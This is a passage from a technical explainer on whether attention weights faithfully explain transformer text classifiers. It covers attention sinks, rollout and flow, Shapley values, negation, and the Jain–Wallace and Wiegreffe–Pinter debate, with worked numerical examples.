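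Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to [SEP] when they have nothing to add. Two of their results support this, as do the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. First, more than 90% of [SEP]'s own attention went to the separators themselves. If [SEP] collected a summary of the text for other positions to read, its attention should spread over the whole text. Second, they measured how much BERT's error in predicting hidden words would change with each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where the attention to [SEP] becomes high, this gradient was very small for [SEP], so somewhat more or less attention there made little difference to the error.

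These measurements come from BERT before fine-tuning, but the pattern persists after it. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One attention head in this model often put almost all its attention on [SEP], full stops and commas. These tokens had small value vectors, so the head left the other tokens' vectors nearly unchanged. For some texts, it moved part of its attention to other words and updated the vectors at only some positions.

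If sinks exist because softmax weights must sum to 1, a head that can add nothing to the output should not form them. Bondarenko and colleagues tested a modified softmax that stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1, so a weight can be exactly zero. BERT trained this way predicted hidden words slightly better than the original. The maximum of the extreme internal values that accompany sinks fell from about 735 to about 20.

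*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports a similar test on a language model with 124 million parameters. The ordinary model put 6.0% of its attention on the first token, whose value vectors were 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. When the heads could put weight on an empty slot instead, the first token's share of attention fell to 0.5% and the length ratio rose to 0.99.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for tasks in which the model should do nothing until a trigger appears. A variant without the softmax does not need one. The proof doesn't cover every sink in a trained model, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks arise in different ways in different architectures.

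### Sinks that do contribute

A sink with a very high weight can still push a little against the rest of the text. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the first token's value vectors in five LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models. Their median length was only .05 to .30 times that of a typical value vector, but they tended to point slightly away from the other tokens' vectors.

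Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in image models. One kind has value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length and lets a head do nothing. The other has vectors of normal length and passes the same information to every position. Both kinds produce similar attention grids, so we can't tell from the weights alone whether a sink matters.

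Models that process both images and text show the same contrast. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten of them in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. In four models with clear sinks, a few parts of the image received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the keys of these sinks so that they no longer attracted attention. The models' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but their attention maps changed completely. The part of the image with the most attention was never the object the question was about before the edit, but it was that object in 16% to 72% of the images afterwards. In Gemma 4, however, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the model's output.

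These models are larger than the usual text classifier and differ from it in other ways. For BERT, it is better to measure the value vectors of [CLS] and [SEP] after fine-tuning than to assume they are small.

### What dropping the special tokens hides

Even if [SEP] passes on almost nothing, it can still affect the verdict by reducing the attention left for other tokens. Leaving it off the map and renormalising can therefore hide its effect.

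In the example, [SEP] has a *u* of 0 and contributes nothing. But if we removed it from both heads and renormalised, the output would fall from −.60 to about −1.39. Half of head 2's attention goes to [SEP], which halves the effect of the words in that head. Without [SEP], the weight of "dull" there would double from .30 to .60. A map that omits [SEP] shows the relative weights of the words but not how much [SEP] reduces their effect in each head.

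Fesser and colleagues found the same effect in image models. Setting the value vectors of an empty sink to zero hardly changed the model's internal representations. Blocking attention to the sink did change them, because the heads then had to attend to tokens with real content.

A renormalised map also doesn't show where the sink's attention would otherwise have gone. Renormalising divides that attention among the words in proportion to their scores, but a real model may distribute it differently. When Zhang and colleagues disabled the image sinks in the four models, the freed attention went to a sink in the text, and none went to the object in question.

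If a special token passes on information, dropping it removes part of the explanation. Suppose *u* for [SEP] in head 2 were −2 instead of 0. Its contribution would be −.50, larger in size than that of "charming". The output would fall to −1.10, but the map of the three words would not change.

Removing [CLS] and [SEP] leaves other sinks, such as full stops and commas, on the map, and renormalising the remaining weights makes their colours stronger. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports sinks besides the first token in 11 model families. They form in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers, so a fixed list of tokens to exclude may miss them. Excluding all punctuation would remove too much, because an exclamation mark can matter to a sentiment classifier.

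A developer can at least print the special tokens' share of the attention beside the map. For a one-layer classifier, signed contributions are better because they need no renormalising and add up to the output. If the displayed words contribute +.35 and −.95 but the output is −1.10, the missing −.50 must come from a token the map left out.

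## What changes when the classifier has many layers?

In a one-layer classifier, each value vector comes from a single token, so weighting it by attention gives that token's contribution. In the last layer of BERT, each value vector comes from a position that eleven earlier layers have changed. If [CLS] puts half its attention on the position of "dull", we still need to know how much of the vector at that position comes from "dull".

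### How far the words mix

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in the smaller BERT before fine-tuning. They used 408 sentence pairs with an average of 58 tokens. For every position and layer, they calculated how strongly the vector there responds to a small change in each input token. The share of token *i* in the vector at position *j* after layer *l* is

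$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial e_j^{l} / \partial x_i \right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial e_j^{l} / \partial x_k \right\rVert}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token *i* and $e_j^l$ is the vector at position *j*.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

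By this measure, about nine tenths of the information at a typical position in the last layer comes from other tokens. A map that colours "dull" by its last-layer attention treats all the information at that position as if it came from the word "dull".

The position still keeps a clear trace of its own word. That word's 10.7% share is about six times the 1.7% it would have if all 58 tokens contributed equally. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear function to identify the original token at a position from its final vector, and it was right 93% of the time.

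Most of the added information came from nearby tokens, but for [CLS] it came mainly from the tokens around the separator between the two sentences. This is probably because BERT's original training included predicting whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning on a different task could change this pattern.

Residual connections slow the mixing between positions. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) compares what a position receives from other positions with what it keeps of its own vector. The comparison includes layer normalisation, which rescales each vector after the residual connection. Other positions supplied an average of 18.8% in each layer of the smaller BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa. The attention weights alone would give 97.1% for BERT, because positions attend little to themselves. The residual connection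 accounts for most of the gap because it carries much longer vectors than the heads produce.

A position can take in only 18.8% from elsewhere and still keep only 30.6% of its own token after one layer, because the two studies measure mixing differently. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from all other positions before measuring the length of the sum, so vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Brunner and colleagues measure the size of each effect separately and then add up the sizes, so dozens of small influences make a large total. Their measure also includes the feed-forward block.

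The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from other words. It can still change how much each word counts, because its input already mixes information from several words. Suppose one entry of a vector receives +2 from "good" and −3 from "not", for a total of −1. A function that sets negative numbers to zero, roughly like the one BERT uses, would output 0, so the +2 from "good" would be lost.

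Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how much each component of a layer changes which positions influence each other most. They ranked all pairs of positions by how strongly one influences the other, before and after each component, and subtracted the correlation between the two rankings from 1, so 0 means the order stayed the same. In the smaller BERT, the average was .21 for the feed-forward network and .27 for the layer normalisation that follows it. The feed-forward network changed the order most in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11, so some of the largest changes, which no attention map shows, happen shortly before the classifier's prediction.

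### Last layer, mean or rollout

Chen and colleagues point out that using the last layer, the usual choice, ignores how information moved through earlier layers and may overweight tokens that stand out only there.

Some researchers choose a middle layer instead. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) uses layer 8 of BERT and calls the choice "pragmatic". It relies on earlier findings that the middle layers combine grammar with local meaning, while the last layers are more specific to the task. However, a layer rich in grammatical information is not necessarily the one that most affects the classifier's decision.

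Averaging over all layers avoids having to choose one, but it assumes that each position represents the same word in every layer, which the measurements by Brunner and colleagues call into question. It also misses the indirect influence of words. If the position of "good" takes in information from "not" in layer 1, and [CLS] attends to that position in layer 2, the [CLS] rows contain only the second step, so the score for "not" leaves out this influence.

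Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed attention rollout to follow such routes. It has three steps:

1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, which gives a matrix $\bar{W}^{(l)}$.
2. Account for the residual connection by averaging this matrix with the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

   $$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{W}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

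3. Multiply the matrices of all layers and take the [CLS] row of the result:

   $$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Multiplying the attention matrices across layers treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. For each input token, this method multiplies the proportions along every path to the final [CLS] vector, then adds the products.

### A worked rollout

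The table gives the head-averaged attention weights for a two-layer classifier whose input has three tokens, [CLS], "not" and "good". For layer 2 it shows only the [CLS] row, because the other two rows cannot affect the prediction.

| Attending position | [CLS] | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | .80 | .10 | .10 |
| Layer 1, "not" | .10 | .80 | .10 |
| Layer 1, "good" | .10 | .80 | .10 |
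| Layer 2, [CLS] | .20 | .30 | .50 |

Averaging with the identity matrix gives:

| Attending position | [CLS] | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | .90 | .05 | .05 |
| Layer 1, "not" | .05 | .90 | .05 |
| Layer 1, "good" | .05 | .40 | .55 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | .60 | .15 | .25 |

Information from the word "not" can reach the final [CLS] vector through any of the three positions in between. The score of "not" is .60 × .05 + .15 × .90 + .25 × .40 = .265. The score of "good" is .60 × .05 + .15 × .05 + .25 × .55 = .175.

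| Method | [CLS] | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | .20 | .30 | .50 |
| Mean of the two [CLS] rows | .50 | .20 | .30 |
| Rollout | .56 | .265 | .175 |
| Rollout with an attention share of .2 | .81 | .09 | .10 |

The last layer and the mean both rank "good" first, but rollout ranks "not" first, because much of what [CLS] takes from the position of "good" came from "not".

The last row of the table gives attention a share of .2 and the residual connection .8, instead of splitting them equally. These shares are closer to the mixing that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in 2021, and they put "good" narrowly ahead again. The equal split implies that other positions supply 48.6% of each vector in the smaller BERT, more than twice the 18.8% that Kobayashi and colleagues estimated. A developer who uses rollout should therefore check whether the ranking changes when attention has a smaller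 share.

The order of multiplication matters too. Chen and colleagues print the product with layer 1 on the left and the last layer on the right, the reverse of Abnar and Zuidema's order. In the example, "good" would still rank first with the reversed product, whatever the two missing rows of layer 2 contained.

Abnar and Zuidema found that attention rollout agreed with leave-one-out much better than last-layer attention did on a grammar task. For a film-review classifier, however, rollout agreed with gradients only slightly better than last-layer attention did. In the deletion tests of *Contrast-CAT* (2025), rollout often did no better than raw attention.

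### Attention flow and Shapley values

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final [CLS] vector. The smallest weight on a path, rather than the product of its weights, limits how much the path can carry.

In the example, "not" can send .05 through the position of [CLS], .15 through its own and .25 through that of "good", a total of .45. The total for "good" is .05 + .05 + .25 = .35, and [CLS] gets .70. Flow and rollout both rank "not" above "good", but the relative gap is smaller with flow. Abnar and Zuidema likewise found that flow tends to spread its scores over a set of tokens, while rollout is more focused. Flow also takes much longer to compute. Doubling a text's length increases the computation about 16-fold for flow and fourfold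 for rollout.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gives a theoretical argument for attention flow. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, have useful guarantees. For example, a player who never changes the payoff gets a value of zero.

Attention weights cannot be Shapley values of any game, except in the degenerate case where no player receives more attention than another. Shapley values must add up to the whole payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. The weights that a position gives out sum to 1, so it always adds exactly 1 to the payoff when it joins a group, and its Shapley value would have to be 1. This contradicts the fact that positions receive different amounts of attention. The same argument rules out rollout. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values either, except in special cases,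 so this result is not a reason to prefer leave-one-out to attention.

The proof that flows are Shapley values requires three conditions. All players must come from the same layer, such as the input tokens. The payoff must be the total flow. The flow must also stay as first computed for the whole network, even when some players are absent. Removing a token then lowers the payoff by exactly that token's flow.

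Metzger, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity later in the network. In the example, the pipes into the final [CLS] vector have a total capacity of 1, but the separate flows of the three tokens add up to 1.50. If "not" were absent, "good" could use some of the capacity that "not" had taken. Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing each token's flow separately and defining the payoff as the sum of these flows. They call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial, because in this game no token affects what another adds.

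*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) raises the further problem that the maximum flow through the whole network may not be unique. In the example, a total flow of 1 could include any amount from 0 to .35 from "good". Shapley values are unique for a given game, so the paper considers the 2021 claim disproved and uses a regularised version of the flow problem instead. The claim could still hold if each solution defines its own game with its own Shapley values, but the choice between solutions would then be arbitrary.

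Even a sound proof would establish little about the verdict, because the payoff is attention. Two classifiers with identical attention weights would have identical flows even if their verdicts were opposite. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the payoff is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values. SHAP's scores concern the verdict because its payoff is the classifier's output.

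### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights and a fixed share for the residual connection, leaving out the value vectors, layer normalisation and the feed-forward blocks. Its scores, like the attention weights, have no sign. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the scores also do not depend on which class scores highest.

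Another problem with depth is that when many such matrices are multiplied, the rows of the product tend to become alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with a coefficient κ, half the largest total difference between any two rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have nothing in common. They show that when κ is small, every row is close to the average of all the rows. In their models, which predict a person's age from blood measurements and similar data, κ fell with depth.

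If, in each layer, all positions have the same attention weights, then after twelve layers the rows of the rollout matrix differ only in an extra share of $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.02%, for each position's own token. The [CLS] row is then nearly identical to the row for a comma and explains the classifier's prediction no better. Biccari and colleagues add that matrix multiplication alone can produce similar rows, so such rows are not evidence that a model has learned anything.

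*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows a related problem in BERT, RoBERTa and four other language models. Rollout concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, as in the attention sinks described earlier, and the maps of different sentences were hard to tell apart. Maps this similar cannot explain why a classifier gives two texts different labels.

Leaving out some layers may help. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) found that attention in an image classifier was noisy in the early layers and drifted to the background in the final ones. Rollout over a selected range of layers ending with the last one identified relevant parts of the image better than either full rollout or the last layer alone. The best range for a text classifier could differ.

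### Why one score per word cannot express negation

Even a perfect account of how information moves between layers would not solve every problem, because some effects belong to words in combination. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these outputs, where positive numbers favour a positive verdict:

| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −2 |

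The separate effects of the two words add up to +1.5, but the output for "not good" is −2. The remaining −3.5 is an interaction, an effect that occurs only when both words are present.

A method with one score per word has to assign this −3.5 to individual words. Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −1.5, because removing it raises the output from −2 to −0.5. The Shapley value averages this −1.5 with the +2 that "good" adds on its own, which gives +0.25. A reader can't tell from either number that "good" is a positive word whose effect "not" reverses. An attention map shows even less, because its weights have no signs.

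A transformer can combine the two words by moving information from "not" to the position of "good" and transforming the mixture there. [CLS] can then attend to that position. Last-layer attention highlights "good" strongly, which a reader may take as praise. Rollout also highlights "not", but it adds the .10 that travels through the position of "good" to the weight from other routes, so the final score does not show that the model combined the two words.

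SLALOM, which gives each token a value and an importance, cannot express this negation either. Its output is a weighted average of the values, so with values of +2 and −0.5 it cannot reach −2. Leemann and colleagues, who proposed SLALOM, acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases.

Their proof that transformers cannot represent additive models, outlined in the previous section, concerns a different obstacle, which arises even without negation. The argument about repeated words holds for any number of layers, because each layer passes identical vectors to the next. A transformer without position embeddings can therefore match an additive model only if its output is constant or depends solely on the first token.

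No fixed list of word scores, whether from attention or another method, can be added up to give the classifier's exact output for every text. A developer also cannot subtract a word's averaged attention score from the total to predict the output without that word.

The proof leaves open whether averaged attention ranks the words of a particular text correctly, because attention scores are computed anew for each text and can rank words without being added up. It also leaves open whether an additive approximation can work well for small changes to one text, which is the kind LIME is designed to find. Experiments are needed to measure how large the errors are in practice.

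The proof also gives no reason to prefer SHAP or LIME to attention, because both describe the classifier with additive scores. Leemann and colleagues ran SHAP on their BERT and GPT-2 models with texts that repeated "perfect", where each copy should have added 1.5 to the output. SHAP scored the word too high in short texts and too low in long ones, because it divided nearly the same total among the copies, however many there were.

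If a developer suspects that two words interact, four runs of the classifier are enough to check. They use the full text, the text without each word in turn, and the text without both:

$$\text{interaction} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{only the first}) - f(\text{only the second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

For "not good", this gives −2 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3.5. Checking every pair takes much more computation, since a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs. Larger groups of words can also interact.

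## Would different attention weights give the same verdict?

An attention map attributes a classifier's verdict to the words with the highest weights. If the classifier would have reached the same verdict with its attention on other words, that attribution looks arbitrary. Jain and Wallace based their 2019 case against attention as an explanation on this argument, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year. Most of the experiments in the dispute used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to averaged scores from a transformer.

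### Two conditions for an explanation

Jain and Wallace expected faithful attention weights to agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients and leave-one-out. They also expected different weights to lead to different predictions, because otherwise the different weights would explain the same prediction equally well.

Jain and Wallace trained their main classifier, a recurrent network with a single attention layer on top, on seven tasks with two labels each. Two tasks used film reviews, and the others used tweets about drug side effects, posts about hockey or baseball, news about business or world affairs, and hospital discharge summaries (one set for detecting diabetes, one for telling acute from chronic anaemia). Texts averaged 19 tokens in the shorter film-review collection and 2,188 in the anaemia summaries. For comparison, they also trained a classifier that processes each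 word separately before the attention layer, so a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which reflects how often two measures put a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if the measures agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. The table gives the range of the average τ over the seven tasks and both labels.

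| Classifier | Attention compared with | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | gradients | .08 to .47 |
| Recurrent | leave-one-out | .05 to .44 |
| Without context | gradients | .65 to .81 |

In the recurrent classifier, attention and gradients agreed on roughly 54% to 74% of word pairs, compared with 83% to 91% without context.

Most words in a text matter little, and their ranking by importance is partly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the result. Noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet these two agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace instead suspect the recurrent layer, because it mixes information from other words into the vector at each position.

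### Shuffled and replaced weights

To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the word vectors unchanged, and recorded the median change in the prediction. One negative film review had a predicted probability of .01 of being positive, and its attention map highlighted "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only .006. The change was also small for many other texts, including some in which one word had a very high weight.

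Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the probability by no more than .01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of .69 when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search came close to the maximum. In the review above, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction was still .01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

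Summaries that the classifier labelled as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same result. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these texts strongly indicate diabetes, so the classifier has to attend to them.

The weights matter more when the output depends heavily on which position gets the attention. As in the one-layer classifier described earlier, let *u* be the output that a position would produce if it had all the attention. The actual output is a weighted average of the *u* values, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Suppose the recurrent layer has spread the negative signal through the review and *u* is between −5 and −4 at every position. Any weights then give a probability between .007 and .018. If instead "waste" has a *u* of −9 and a weight of .50, and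 *u* is 0 for every other word, the probability is .01, but it rises to .50 if all the attention moves to other words.

If a prediction barely changes under different attention weights, that suggests many positions carry the same signal. In that case, an attention map shows which positions the classifier read the signal from, but not which words produced it.

### The reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* calls the experiments on agreement convincing and disputes only those with altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a trained component computes the attention weights from the text, and that the rest of the classifier learned to work with that component. Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained classifier would produce them. It would also be surprising if no alternative weights gave the same output, because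 a two-label classifier outputs a single number, while the longer film reviews average 179 tokens, each with its own weight.

They also object that a verdict can have more than one explanation. If a review contains both "superb" and "delightful", either word might be enough for a positive verdict, and a map that highlights only one of them is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace had considered this case and thought a classifier should then highlight all the sufficient words.

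This objection works when the alternative weights fall on other evidence in the text, but not when they fall on "was", which is not a reason to call a film bad. The vector at that position can support the verdict only because it contains information from other words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of recurrent classifier, using all the tasks except the tweets.

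They trained a version of each classifier in which every position always had the same attention weight. The table compares its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, with that of the ordinary classifier.

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | .775 | .706 |
| Anaemia | .938 | .899 |
| Film reviews, long (IMDb) | .902 | .879 |
| Film reviews, short (SST) | .831 | .822 |
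| Hockey or baseball | .942 | .934 |
| Business or world news | .964 | .960 |

Learned attention barely improved results on the last three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." They leave the hockey and news tasks out of their other tests but keep the short film reviews as a borderline case.

The hockey task also produced the lowest correlations with gradients in the original study (.08 and .13). Excluding the hockey and news tasks narrows the recurrent classifier's range of correlations from .08–.47 to .37–.47. These are more consistent, but still far below those of the classifier without context.

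**Different random seeds.** Attention weights may vary between training runs even when nobody tries to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more classifiers with different random seeds and compared their weights with the original ones. The weights for short film reviews were surprisingly stable. The weights for texts about patients without diabetes varied widely between runs, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these texts less remarkable. This variation is still a problem for users of attention maps, because retraining a classifier on the same data could change its map.

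If attention weights identify informative words, they should help another model. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using a set of weights. They compared uniform weights, weights the simple network learned itself, weights from the recurrent classifier, and weights from an "adversary", a second recurrent classifier trained to produce different attention weights.

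| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| Learned by the simple network | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
| Recurrent classifier | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| Adversary | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

In all four tasks, the recurrent classifier's weights helped the simple network more than its own weights did. On IMDb, they raised the simple network's F1 score to .905, about the same as the recurrent classifier's .902. The adversary's weights were much worse except on anaemia, where they worked as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the large share of positive cases and to a few telling words in such texts, which also kept the adversary's weights closer to the original ones.

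Ordinary training clearly produces weights that are far from arbitrary. But the test measures how useful those weights are to a different model, and they could be useful there even if the recurrent classifier hardly depended on them. The recurrent classifier also computes its weights after reading the whole text, so the weights may contain information about context that the simple network could not have extracted.

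Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second classifier, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different positions. This answers the objection that nobody had shown a real classifier with alternative weights. The adversary had to use one set of parameters for all texts, which is much harder than choosing new weights for each text.

They succeeded on all four tasks. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 score of .906 although its weights diverged from the original classifier's by .405 on average. Another adversary's weights diverged by .615, close to the maximum of .69, and its F1 score was .905. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by .022 on average, compared with .011 for a classifier trained only to imitate the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that alternative weights exist for some tasks and that this should worry anyone looking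 for one true explanation. They also show that choosing weights separately for each text had made attention seem easier to change than it is.

The adversary with a divergence of .615 supplied the weights that lowered the simple network's score to .700. Wiegreffe and Pinter see this drop as evidence that normal attention learns something meaningful, which the adversary lost. But the adversary still classified reviews as well as the original model. A recurrent classifier can therefore perform normally while its attention is a poor guide to the informative words, which supports Jain and Wallace's warning.

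*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the large literature that the dispute soon produced. It includes work by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who showed that models can be trained to display misleading attention maps.

### How many items must go before the verdict changes?

In 2019, Serrano and Smith applied a lower standard to attention by testing whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors represent. Their classifiers assigned each question to one of ten topics and each review to one of five or ten ratings. Some classifiers had a final attention layer over words, others over sentences. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran only the final classification step.

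Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. When it did not, the two items' weights were generally close. But the effect was often small. In recurrent classifiers with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. This surprised Serrano and Smith because these classifiers typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

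They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Removing the items with the highest attention weights first often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking items by gradient, which measures how much the probability of the predicted class changes with each attention weight, was usually better. In each of the 16 classifiers whose vectors included context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more.

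The likely reason is that attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether an item counts for or against the verdict. Suppose three items have weights of .50, .30 and .20, and their *u* values are −1, +3 and −0.5. The output is +.30, so the verdict is positive. Removing the item with the highest weight raises the output to +1.60, because that item counted against the verdict. The verdict becomes negative only after the second item is also removed. In this simple classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to an attention weight is *u*, so removing items in order of gradient starts with the second item. That single removal lowers the output to −.86 and changes the verdict.

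In 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing the item with the highest gradient changed the decision less often than removing the item with the highest attention weight. When items were ranked by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight, removing the top item changed the decision more often than ranking by attention alone did in all 24.

When attention covered hundreds of words, a large share of them often had to be removed before the decision changed, even with the better rankings. A softmax usually gives a few words high weights and the rest very low ones. A reader would therefore see a few strongly coloured words and assume that they determined the decision, although the classifier would have made the same decision without them.

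The amount of context made a large difference here too. Attention weights are most informative about words when each vector still represents a single word. Decisions changed sooner when each vector included only a word's close neighbours, and much sooner when it included no context. Without context, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with the high correlations Jain and Wallace found for their classifier without context.

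### Exactly the same output from different weights

Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that kept the prediction nearly the same. Brunner and colleagues proved that in a transformer, different weights can leave the output of an attention head exactly the same, so that everything the network computes afterwards, including the verdict, is identical.

An attention head can produce the same output from different weights. Suppose a head has three tokens whose value vectors each have one entry, equal to 1 for the first token, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. Weights of (.20, .60, .20) give an output of .20 × 1 + .60 × 2 + .20 × 3 = 2. The output is also 2 with weights of (.40, .20, .40), (0, 1, 0) or (.50, 0, .50). We therefore can't tell from the output whether the head put all of its weight on the second token or none.

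In general, adding a change $\delta_j$ to each weight $\alpha_j$ makes no difference to the head's output if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0, \qquad \alpha_j + \delta_j \ge 0$$

The first condition keeps the output the same, the second keeps the sum of the weights at 1, and the third prevents negative weights. If the value vectors have $d_v$ entries, the first two conditions give $d_v + 1$ equations for *n* unknowns, which leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the weights. The third condition limits only the size of the change, because softmax weights are always above zero and so can decrease slightly without becoming negative.

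In the smaller BERT, value vectors have 64 entries. With a text of 128 tokens, there are therefore at least 128 − 64 = 64 independent ways to change a head's attention weights without changing its output, or 63 if the weights must still sum to 1. At BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, there are at least 447 ways that keep the sum at 1.

Short texts may not have this problem. The proof guarantees alternative weights only for texts of 66 tokens or more, so it doesn't cover a tweet or a single sentence. It also doesn't guarantee that the alternatives look different. If the weights in the three-token example were .90, .05 and .05, the first token's weight could vary only between .85 and .925 without changing the output, so the map would look much the same.

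Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts became longer. The high attention to [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared, as did a peak for punctuation in the last layers. This fits the other evidence that heads attend to such tokens when they contribute little to the output. But effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so it cannot be displayed in the usual shades of one colour.

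Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, propose a version that does sum to 1, which they call efficient attention. They accept that ordinary weights are not unique but argue that efficient attention restores the value of attention weights as explanations. In their experiments, when ordinary and adversarial weights gave the same predictions, their efficient attention was also the same, up to rounding. Replacing one set of efficient weights with another changed the predictions.

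Naim and Asher also incorrectly state that efficient weights can never be negative. For the three-token head with weights of .90, .05 and .05, their method gives about .76, .33 and −.09, which sum to 1 and preserve the output of 1.15. Even without this error, a unique weight would not necessarily be faithful. Efficient attention has the same value for every class and does not show whether a token supports the verdict.

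The objection that attention weights cannot be set independently of the rest of the model also applies to the algebra. Brunner and colleagues consider how a head uses its weights, but the head must also be able to compute the alternatives from its queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the key vectors also matters. With the keys fixed, a BERT head can change the weights of one position only through the 64 entries of its query. Matching the original output imposes 64 conditions, which generally rules out gradual changes. The head may therefore be unable to produce many of the alternative weights for that text.

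### From one attention layer to many heads

Bibal and colleagues note that few studies in the debate examine multi-head attention. The available evidence suggests that some of the arguments apply to transformers but others need revision.

The argument from weak correlations has become much less convincing. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with newer measures on a recurrent classifier and on DistilBERT, using attention rollout for the latter. The table shows some of the average τ values for IMDb film reviews. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two ways of estimating SHAP scores.

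| Pair of measures | Recurrent | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | .20 | .13 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | .22 | .18 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | .65 | .11 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | .70 | .11 |

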